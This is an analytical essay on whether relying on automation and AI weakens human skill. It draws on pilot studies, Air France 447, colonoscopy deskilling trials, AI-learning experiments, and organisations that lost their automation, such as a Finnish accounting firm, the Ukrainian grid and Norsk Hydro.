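Total flying hours did not predict how well a pilot did. Hours in older, less automated airliners made some difference to how smoothly pilots moved the controls, but none to how accurately they held speed and course. Recent practice mattered more. The pilots had flown an average of 25 flights in the previous month but only about three long approaches by hand, and those who had flown more of these approaches held their speed more steadily (a correlation of 0.44). Ebbatson compared recent practice with more than 70 measures of performance and found a significant link with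 12, when chance alone would produce about four.

Pilots who enjoy hand-flying or are good at it may do more of it, in which case their skill could be wrongly attributed to practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) is less prone to this problem because it compared pilots by the type of route they flew. Long-haul pilots may land only two or three times a month, while short-haul pilots may land 16 or 17 times. The study tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, including captains and first officers from both groups, on an approach flown on raw data. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways, but the result agrees with Ebbatson's.

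These findings conflict less with the 747 results than they first appear to. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, whereas the other two studies also detected small differences in flying precision. For the fallback test, the first method measures whether pilots stay above the minimum service level, and the others measure how far their performance has slipped towards it. A pilot who has lost a good deal of precision can still land safely on a calm day, but has less room for error with a failed engine and a crosswind.

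Ebbatson's results are a warning for a plant or hospital that plans to rely on its experienced staff, because thousands of hours of manual work early in a career may not make up for a lack of practice in the past month. All three studies are at least ten years old, so they can't show how well pilots who have joined airlines since then would do.

### Air France 447

At 2:10:05 on June 1, 2009, the autopilot disconnected on an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris over the Atlantic, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, the speed readings had become wrong, probably because ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, so two copilots had to take over.

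The copilots' control inputs destabilised the aircraft. They did not connect the false readings with the procedure for dealing with them, and they did not recognise the approaching stall or diagnose it once it began. The aircraft was already stalling when the captain came back, a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, and all 228 people on board died. The copilots had at most 90 seconds to prevent the stall, compared with the 30 minutes that the chemical-plant proposal gives operators to take over.

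In a summary of its findings, BEA (2012) listed a lack of training in high-altitude manual handling and in the procedure for speed readings among the factors behind these events. The investigators thought that shock at the disconnection explained the pilot's excessive inputs. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, they add that the lack of training for the delicate handling required at high altitude "amplified" the problem.

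The copilots faced an emergency that other people had made more likely. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* describes probe icing as a known deficiency. Airbus and Air France had begun modifying their aircraft but had not yet modified this one, and the European regulator had decided not to require the change. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash* (2012) adds that Air France was inspected less than its smaller rivals. BEA also made recommendations about cockpit design, simulators and how airlines learn from incidents.

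The crash is evidence that an organisation can go for years without preparing people for a particular loss of automation, and discover this only when it happens. It is weaker evidence that automation erodes skill, though people often cite it as proof of that. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues, 2022), for example, calls skill degradation a key factor, but the sentence it quotes from BEA concerns missing training. That sentence doesn't show that the copilots had once been able to fly by hand at high altitude and then lost the ability.

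### What regulators ask of pilots

According to Casner and colleagues, American rules let pilots go almost two years without flying and still fly by visual rules without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly by instrument rules. The stricter limit reflects the finding that cognitive skills fade sooner. It does little to maintain the skills of a pilot who flies 600 hours a year but leaves almost all the work to automation.

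The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deals with that problem mainly by requiring airlines to train pilots in manual flight and by issuing guidance. In its advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA says that every pilot should be "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft" and that airlines should identify suitable opportunities for hand-flying on ordinary flights. The circular isn't legally binding, and an airline can propose another way to meet the training rules.

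Before the Air France investigation ended, the French investigators (BEA) recommended mandatory training in manual flying at high altitude, The Independent reported. They noted that neither copilot had recently had any. BEA addressed its recommendations to the European and American regulators, among others, but safety recommendations aren't binding. IATA, the airlines' international trade association, also advises regular manual practice. In a passage that Veitch and colleagues quote, it warns that continuous use of automation could leave pilots less able to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble.

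Practising manual flying with passengers on board carries risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand because the weather was fairly good. They left the flight director in the wrong mode and ended up slightly too high, then switched the flight director off and continued on raw data. The pilot could not hold the approach steady or keep up the speed, and the tail struck the runway, causing substantial damage. Some pilots told Ebbatson that they felt caught, because they risk straying outside the limits if they switch off the automation and their skills fade if they leave it on.

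When pilots switch off the autopilot, they mainly practice the skills they are least likely to lose. Casner and colleagues doubt that following a flight director by hand is enough even to maintain instrument scanning. They suggest practicing navigation and fault diagnosis more often, and cite evidence that computer-based simulators can help. Pilots could make mistakes in these simulators without putting passengers at risk.

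### What the safety record can show

Flying became much safer while automation spread, which is a good argument for automation as a whole. The FAA also credits major improvements in the design of these systems, in training and in how crews use them. But a good overall accident record doesn't show whether pilots can still take over, even though we might expect the record to have got worse if they had lost skills that mattered.

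Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that the automation drops out on 1,000 of every million flights, and that the crew fails to cope in one case in a hundred, causing ten accidents. Better equipment then cuts the dropouts to 100, while lack of practice raises the crews' failure rate to three in a hundred. Accidents fall from ten to three, although crews are now three times as likely to fail when they have to take over. To detect this decline in skill, an investigator would have to look only at the flights on which the automation dropped out.

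Passengers would be right to prefer the second arrangement. But according to AeroSafety World's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, the FAA said when it announced the draft circular that loss of control in flight remained one of the leading causes of accidents. It named crews' failure to manage the flight path as a contributing factor. That doesn't prove that manual skills have declined either, since a cause can remain a leading one while accidents of every kind become rarer.

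The trade also works only while dropouts are rare and affect one aircraft at a time. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June 2026 affected every customer at once. If the automation in the invented example dropped out on all million flights at once, crews would have to take over every flight, and the less practised crews would have 30,000 accidents, compared with 10,000 for the earlier crews.

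## Does working with AI weaken what people can do without it?

The research on plant procedures and manual flying deals with conventional automation, or with people who stopped practising. For AI, the most discussed evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how well Polish doctors performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their clinics introduced it.

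In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel to look for cancers and adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Removing adenomas helps prevent cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the proportion of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer, and higher rates are associated with better prevention. AI can help by marking suspected growths on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 36.7% without AI and 44.7% with it.

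### A fall in unaided detection

Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. It then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies under the new arrangement. Nineteen endoscopists performed the 1,443 examinations. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

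Before the AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The rate fell at all four centres, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

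The confidence interval doesn't account for other changes that winter. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found less because they were busier and more tired. But the centres had lost their screening work, so their total workload may not have risen nearly as much as the number of examinations in the study. A change in the patients is at least as plausible an explanation. Patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas, and the researchers didn't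 know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

The study also had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find. Its before-and-after design had no comparison group of clinics working without AI over the same winter, so it can show that detection fell, but not that the AI caused it.

In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the autumn. In an earlier trial, this product had raised detection by about a fifth, so we might expect about 34% if the doctors and patients had not changed. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rates both with and without AI, or the doctors may have become less careful whether the AI was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if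 AI does make unaided work worse, randomised trials that compare aided and unaided work will exaggerate its benefit.

Even if the AI was responsible, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and thought the endoscopists might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when the AI is off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the image less when AI was marking polyps. A lapse in attention matters as much as a lost skill for the fallback test on a clinic's first morning without AI, but the endoscopists could probably correct it much faster.

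The growths they missed may also have been the less dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and they found six cancers before and eight after. With numbers this small, the study could easily have missed a real change in cancer detection.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists who can rely on AI to spot growths may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, reallocation becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need when the AI is absent or wrong, a condition close to the fallback test. However, the study had no data on whether the endoscopists did anything better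 than before. In a published reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own work as "hypothesis-generating".

### Studies that found no loss

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion. The study followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre (53 of them, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) from January 2021 to December 2023. Half the examination rooms had AI. The researchers analysed 4,712 patients, half from rooms with AI and half from rooms without it, matched on their characteristics. Running scores of each endoscopist's detection showed that those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, while the others stayed at about the same level.

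Endoscopists can improve a good deal in three years through ordinary practice. A small loss of skill from using AI could therefore disappear inside a larger gain from experience, and Okumura and colleagues had no group who worked entirely without AI to compare them with. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the results but noted that the team included developers of the AI system. (The editorial also says that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, which is a mistake, since all 19 were experienced.)

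In February 2026, the journal published an exchange of letters about the Japanese results. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors in the rooms without AI had found more of the serious growths and had detected invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suggested that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate is a poor measure of benefit to patients, because AI can raise it without preventing more cancer.

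Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI, and 16 and 72 with it. The cancers averaged about 20 mm across, a size an endoscopist would be unlikely to miss with or without AI, so the team thought hidden differences between the patients were a better explanation. The adenoma counts support the team, because 79 and 72 are close for groups of 2,356 patients each. The percentages in the letters (4.6% and 3.0%) make the adenoma gap look larger, apparently because they are shares of the growths found rather than of the patients. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, because chance would produce one that large only about once in 25 times.

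That dispute is mostly about how well people work with AI. On deskilling, the reply concedes that the effects are hard to separate because the endoscopists worked both with and without AI throughout, and that the studies so far differ too much to support a definitive conclusion.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) took the AI away, which neither the Polish nor the Japanese researchers did. This brings their Norwegian trial closest to the fallback test. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Seven of them were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm,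 which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the growth is.

The inexperienced group's detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after the AI was removed. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, this final rate was almost the same as the starting rate. The experienced group's rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that AI had neither weakened nor improved unaided work in either group.

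| Study | Endoscopists | Unaided work that the researchers compared | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, all experienced | Three months before AI arrived, and days without AI in the three months after | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no novices | Three years in rooms without AI | Rose for those with high detection rates, level for the rest |
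| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced and 6 experienced | Before AI, and after its removal | No significant change in either group |

The results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI might make doctors less attentive on the days they work without it, and that this effect might fade once the AI is removed. If they are right, a hospital that lost its AI could expect its doctors' performance to dip and then recover.

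The Norwegian trial is weaker evidence against deskilling than its headline result suggests. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval extends from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. These endoscopists also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Perhaps they paid it little attention and so never came to rely on it. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. Two years of ordinary learning might also have hidden a loss in this group, as in Japan.

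### Failing to learn

All the Norwegian endoscopists had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so any decline would have been deskilling, the loss of skill they already had. Experiments on learners test instead for never-skilling, the failure to develop a skill in the first place.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with about 1,000 high school students practising mathematics. Some could use an unrestricted chatbot, others had a tutor version that guided them with hints, and a comparison group had no AI. Both AI groups did better than the comparison group during practice. But on an exam taken afterwards without AI, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than the comparison group. Students who had used the guided tutor showed no such loss.

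The 17% reflects that the students learned less from their practice than the comparison group did, not that they became worse at mathematics they already knew. The students who learned least had produced better answers during practice than those without AI, so a school or an employer can't judge learning by the quality of assisted work.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, found a similar result among programmers learning a library that was new to them. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 engineers, mostly junior, who had used Python every week for at least a year. The library, Trio, helps a program handle several jobs at once. One group completed two coding tasks with an AI assistant and the other completed them without one. Both groups then took a quiz on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

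The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a gap Anthropic describes as nearly two letter grades. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 100 times. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group therefore learned a good deal less while saving little or no time.

The gap was widest on debugging, perhaps because people without AI had more mistakes to fix. The Decoder reports that they ran into many more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them understand it. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators. Weak debugging skills may also reduce oversight competence, because an engineer who can't tell why code fails is less able to check what an AI has written.

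These engineers could already program. The experiment measured how much they learned about one library in one sitting, and they might have caught up after a week of using it. The experiment provides no evidence that they lost any of their existing Python skills.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without AI, before and after a phase in which they could ask it for help. They asked more often when help cost less. Those who had asked performed worse in the final test than those who hadn't. Because people chose whether to ask, some of the difference may come from who they were, though the researchers can partly check this using the initial test. The paper links the weaker results to help that replaced people's own reasoning.

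### Developers who would rather not work without AI

Experienced programmers are a better comparison for the veteran operators that a plant would call on. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has tried to measure how AI affects their speed. In early 2025 it found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. That August it began a larger study with 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience. They listed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each.

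By then, many developers did not want to risk having to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

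METR concluded that its estimates of how AI affects speed had become unreliable. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. AI would probably have helped most on the tasks missing from the study. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which likely made people less willing to put up with slower work.

All of this is evidence that the developers were unwilling to work without AI, which doesn't mean they were unable to. METR didn't test whether they had become worse at programming. Comparing their unaided times with those from early 2025 wouldn't show this either, because the developers had chosen different tasks.

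One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Such a developer still expects to be able to do the work by hand, but at a tenth of the speed. That might be enough if a company lost its AI and needed only a few urgent repairs. If it needed the full volume of work to keep a service running, it would fail the fallback test even though the developer's skill was intact. Developers who are unwilling to work by hand could also lose the ability over time through lack of practice.

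### What a share of the code can't show

In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code is code that the company has accepted into its products and internal systems. This self-reported figure does not show that Anthropic's engineers could now do only a fifth of the work themselves.

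The share of a company's code that AI writes doesn't show whether its engineers are getting less practice. Suppose the engineers used to write 100 units of code a month. If they now write 20 and the AI writes 80, the AI's share is 80%. If they still write 100 and the AI adds 400, its share is also 80%, but the engineers are getting as much practice as before. The share also doesn't show whether they understand the code they merge or have stopped reading it.

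Fallback depends on what the engineers could do in the first days after AI was withdrawn, and on how much of the work would have to continue. At a company that delegated most of its coding within about fifteen months, many of the engineers presumably learned to program without AI. Ten years from now, a company could report the same 80% with a staff that had never written much code by hand. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this kind of problem the "stock-formation gap". Data on AI adoption show far more about how people use skills they already have than about whether newcomers are acquiring any. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which companies use AI. To learn about fallback competence, a company would have to give some of its engineers real work without AI and measure the results.

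### Which uses of AI preserve unaided skill?

In the experiments on learners, the effect of AI depended heavily on how people used it. Bastani and colleagues' guided tutor left students to do the reasoning. Shen and Tamkin found something similar when they sorted the programmers who had AI into six patterns of use. Those who handed over all the coding learned little, while those who asked for explanations or asked about the concepts did much better. But only about half of the 52 participants had AI, so each pattern rests on four or five people on average. They also chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

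*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a much larger study, leaves the same doubt. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for patterns in their practice records that might distinguish people who let AI replace their practice from those who used it to practise better. Ordinary users who showed these patterns more strongly improved more slowly, but this was not true of users on the rosters of two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, where AI is banned, those who had moved further towards the same patterns tended to do better without AI. The paper suggests that the qualifying rounds let through people who had used AI to learn and kept out those who had used it as a substitute. If so, an exam without AI can reveal a difference between these groups that is hidden when they work with it.

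The usual advice for people who already have a skill is to keep practising it. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and to audit performance with and without AI separately. The audit would at least show whether there was a problem. It is less certain that the practice periods would help, because the Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their examinations in the later period without AI, far more than any hospital would be likely to schedule for training. If AI caused their detection to fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI, and their detection did not fall. Hospitals may need to check what doctors do on days without AI, for example by timing their inspections and telling them what they missed, rather than just switching the software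 off.

Most of these studies were also short. Shen and Tamkin measured learning within a single session, and the Polish comparison ended three months after the AI arrived. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists typically used AI for a few months before they had to stop. The Japanese study lasted three years, but the AI was still there at the end. No study observed professionals who had used AI every day for years and then lost it. The three colonoscopy studies also included no doctors who had trained with AI from their first examination, although hospitals will increasingly depend on such doctors as the present generation retires.

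## What happened when organisations had to work without their automation?

A Finnish accounting firm retired software that its accountants had relied on for seven years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) reconstructed what happened from interviews in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. They had gone to the firm in 2016 to ask about automation in general, and found accountants struggling with work the software used to do for them. The software followed fixed rules, so most people today wouldn't call it AI, but it did a job that had required professional judgement.

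### An accounting firm retires its software

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees and does bookkeeping for other companies, among other services. The job was fixed-asset accounting. When a company buys a machine or a building, it spreads the cost over several years, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland, the amount in a company's own accounts can differ from the amount in its tax return. Suppose a company buys a €100,000 machine and in the first year deducts €10,000 in its accounts but €25,000 for tax. Somebody has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. Otherwise, the differences pile up and become hard to trace. The law and the tax office offer little practical guidance, so accountants learn the job mainly by doing it.

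The firm bought a specialised program in 2008. Accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program did the calculations and filled in a report that looked like the tax office's own form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed, and one accountant with 15 years at the firm recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

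In 2015, senior managers decided to move everything to one central accounting system. They did not realise how much the accountants had come to rely on the old program. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do that work in spreadsheets. The colleague responsible for keeping up with the rules and training the others disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

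Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences to the assets. The old program had done this automatically, and some of the accountants hadn't known the step existed. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the firm left out the allocation function as a "luxury feature" when it was preparing the new system, and the accountants couldn't ask for a function they didn't know they needed. One of them said it took a year to notice the omission, and according to the same paper, the allocations were missing for two years.

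The firm called in consultants from the old program's vendor, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct reports. According to one accountant, the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. Meanwhile, the accountants taught themselves the job. They studied tax law and the old program's manual, looked up past clients in a copy of the program that still worked offline, and exported its forms to spreadsheets to work out how it had calculated its figures. The firm held workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory. The accountants also wrote manuals so that the knowledge would not be lost again. By the middle of 2017, their skills were clearly improving.

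The firm failed the fallback test because some of the accounts were wrong, even though the accountants never stopped producing them. Shelby's phrase for a degrading AI, "continuously available and continuously wrong", also fits the people who replaced this program. Takeover time would be close to zero if it ended with the first report. It was probably a year or more if it ended when the accountants could produce correct reports without the vendor's help, because they were still struggling in November 2016. The researchers don't give a figure for takeover time, the number of errors or the cost.

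Some of the accountants in this small team had forgotten how to do fixed-asset accounting (deskilling), while at least one had not done it before the program arrived and had never learned how (never-skilling). Nobody could have told the two problems apart while the program was running.

### How reliance hid the loss

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with two feedback loops, one of which concerns the individual accountants. The program made a tedious job easy, and because it was reliable, the accountants stopped worrying about it. They paid less attention to what the job involved, let their knowledge of the rules lapse and sent off reports without checking them properly. As their skills declined, the job became harder to do by hand, and they depended on the program even more.

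In the other loop, the managers saw no reason to enforce training because the program saved time without any visible harm. They had put one accountant in charge of everyone's knowledge, and they encouraged the others to take outside courses but didn't require it. They never tested anyone's knowledge of fixed assets. One accountant remembered tuning out during internal training because the program would take care of any change in the law.

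This account helps explain why nobody noticed. Before they had the program, the accountants regularly dealt with the tax office about errors and unclear entries, and those exchanges would have shown them what they didn't understand. The program eliminated most errors, so the questions largely stopped. When the tax office did ask something, one accountant copied the program's suggested answer. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used that function. The researchers think the function may have encouraged reliance, because people knew they could look up an explanation if they needed one.

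The head of the unit, who was highly proficient in fixed-asset accounting herself, was surprised by how little her staff knew. If an inspector had asked the firm's managers in 2014 whether their accountants could do the job by hand, the managers would probably have said yes in good faith.

The evidence for all this comes from one firm. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, of whom 13 worked at the firm, two at the vendor and one at a national accounting association. Only four had lost skills themselves. The last interviews took place in 2020, five years after the decision, and nobody had ever measured the accountants' skills. The two reports give different figures for how long the firm used the program (over a decade in the 2018 report). The accountants wanted their automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the change had been. Some of the disruption would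 have occurred even with fully skilled staff, because the manual work takes longer and the new system was badly prepared.

The balance-sheet errors are harder to blame on faulty memory or complaints about workload, because clients and the tax agency noticed them. The feedback loops are less certain. The researchers adapted them from a general template in which a quick fix weakens the lasting solution to a problem, then showed the result to professional accountants, who found it relevant and understandable. This gives the loops some support, but it doesn't show that they caused the loss at this firm, let alone how fast they would work elsewhere.

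*AI Debris* also relies heavily on this case to argue that removing an AI system doesn't restore the human capacity it displaced. Its evidence is mainly the 2018 report on the same firm and older work on automation, including Bainbridge's, so it isn't independent confirmation. The paper's own two examples concern other kinds of damage. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down women's applications, but no public evidence shows how three years with the tool affected recruiters' judgement. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud after using an algorithm to flag suspicious claims. An official inquiry documented the harm to the families, but the paper cites no evidence on whether officials could still assess claims without the algorithm.

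Even so, the accounting case makes the claim plausible. After the program was gone, the firm's accountants recovered their skills only after outsiders noticed errors, and they needed paid consultants, compulsory training and many months of practice to do it.

### Running a power grid by hand

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine, attacking all three within half an hour. According to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity security centre E-ISAC and the security training organisation SANS, the attackers got into the companies' office networks through infected Word and Excel files. They stole passwords and probably spent six months or more learning how the companies worked. They then used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers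 at substations, which disconnected the lines.

The attackers also tried to stop the operators from undoing the damage. According to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), they disabled the battery backups at two control centres and the remote controls for many substations, so that operators could not close the breakers from their desks. They erased files on the companies' computers and jammed customer call centres with fake calls. E-ISAC and SANS add that they permanently damaged some of the devices that carried commands to the substations.

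The companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand. One company reported that 30 of its substations were disconnected for three hours. E&E News reported that crews restored all power within six hours, thanks to manual controls dating from Soviet times. Suzanne Spaulding, a senior US security official, credited people who "got in trucks and knew where to go". CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case summary by a NATO-affiliated research centre, also describes on-site staff working by hand and a dispatch centre switching from automatic to manual mode.

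The companies restored power before they had fully restored their automation. The US Department of Homeland Security reported on February 25, 2016 that they were still operating their networks under constraints, so they had kept the supply going this way for at least two months, far longer than the 72 hours in the proposal for chemical plants. The published accounts don't include the number of extra staff this took or the date the companies returned to normal.

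This is the clearest success among the withdrawals, but the manual work was fairly simple. Crews had to find and close the breakers the attackers had opened. They didn't have to diagnose a fault in a process that was still changing, as distillation column operators might. E-ISAC and SANS rate the outage as small for Ukraine's power system as a whole. The crews' everyday work may also have kept them familiar with the substations, in which case remote control had taken away little of their practice. None of these accounts gives the crews' ages or how often they had operated the equipment by hand.

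### Running aluminium plants by hand

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, lost the use of its computers on March 19, 2019, when ransomware spread through its network. Ransomware scrambles files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Hydro refused to pay, isolated its plants and switched many of them to manual operation.

The effects varied widely within Hydro. Its smelters ran almost normally with more manual work, but the plants that press aluminium into shaped profiles had trouble connecting to their production systems, and some stopped. A week after the attack, Hydro put output in that part of the business at 70–80% of normal, except in a unit making building products, which was almost at a standstill. It estimated the cost of the first week at 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost sales and profits in that same part of the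 business.

In June of that year, BBC News reported that long-retired workers had returned to some sites to help run things the old way, and that many production lines had to stop. A factory that can wait several days for its output to recover can reasonably rely on retired workers, but only while they are healthy enough and willing to return.

The table shows how the three cases compare on the quantities that the fallback test uses.

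| Case | Takeover time | Service people reached | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm, 2015 | Probably a year or more for correct work without the vendor; no exact figure | Not measured | Manual work continued for more than a year |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Up to six hours | Power restored, with operating constraints | At least two months |
| Norsk Hydro's profile business, 2019 | Partial output within days; no single figure | 70–80% after a week, almost nothing in one unit | Weeks; no exact figure |

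None of the organisations had published a minimum service level beforehand, so we can't say strictly which of them passed. Hydro's 70–80% might be a pass if the minimum was to avoid injuries and keep most customers supplied, though a builder waiting for parts from the unit that had stopped would probably not consider it one.

### Old hands and old equipment

The three organisations lacked different things. The accountants had spreadsheets, the law and their clients' records, but did not know how to use them properly. The Ukrainian crews knew what to do and still had switches they could operate by hand. Hydro's plants kept their machinery but lost access to systems that helped run it. An organisation that trains its staff could therefore still fail if it has removed the manual controls or keeps the only copy of its order data on the computers it has lost.

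After the attack in Ukraine, Tom Fanning, the head of the American utility Southern Company, said that the industry could be run manually and added, "We used to do it." That past experience is a good reason to think manual operation is possible in principle, but it is not evidence that today's staff could do it. E&E News also quotes Marty Edwards, then in charge of the US government's response team for industrial control systems. He thought manual operation would be easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one with equipment scattered across several states. A crew, however skilled, can restore only one substation at a time.

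Three security specialists wanted utilities to put people and simple, non-programmable controls back at the most important points of the grid. They recalled a worker called Fred who used to sleep at a substation and would change a setting whenever someone asked him to. Cris Thomas, a strategist at a computer security company, called it "a step backward" to pursue manual operation at the expense of better software security. His objection has some force, since every manual control costs money that a company could spend on preventing attacks. But the Ukrainian companies needed a way to restore power after their defences had failed.

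Manual operation can also be necessary when the automation appears to work. Michael Assante, one of the specialists who investigated the Ukrainian attack, pointed out that a utility might not know whether hidden malicious software was still in its equipment, and would have to decide whether to trust its own substations. If it didn't trust them, it would have to operate them manually until engineers had checked or replaced the equipment, which could take much longer than the original outage.

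Written plans don't show whether staff could cope. US regulators reviewed nine power companies and found that all had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout. The regulators then wrote 102 pages on how to improve those plans, including more backup power and tests of whether the plans would work in practice.

### When the AI stops

Unplanned interruptions of AI have provided more encouraging evidence. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support workers at a large business software company. An AI system based on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, suggested replies during their online chats with customers. The workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. With the AI, they resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30% more.

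Technical faults sometimes stopped the AI, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues see how people worked without it. During these outages, the workers were still more productive than they had been before they had the AI. The improvement was greatest among those who had used it longest and followed its suggestions most closely. The researchers conclude that the workers had learned something lasting from it.

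Roughly the opposite happened at the accounting firm, probably because the two systems left people with different work. The accounting program produced a finished report, whereas the support workers still had to read each customer's problem, judge the suggestion and send a reply. Beginners could also see many examples of how a good colleague might answer. Bastani and colleagues' experiment with students found a similar contrast between a chatbot that gave answers and a tutor that gave hints.

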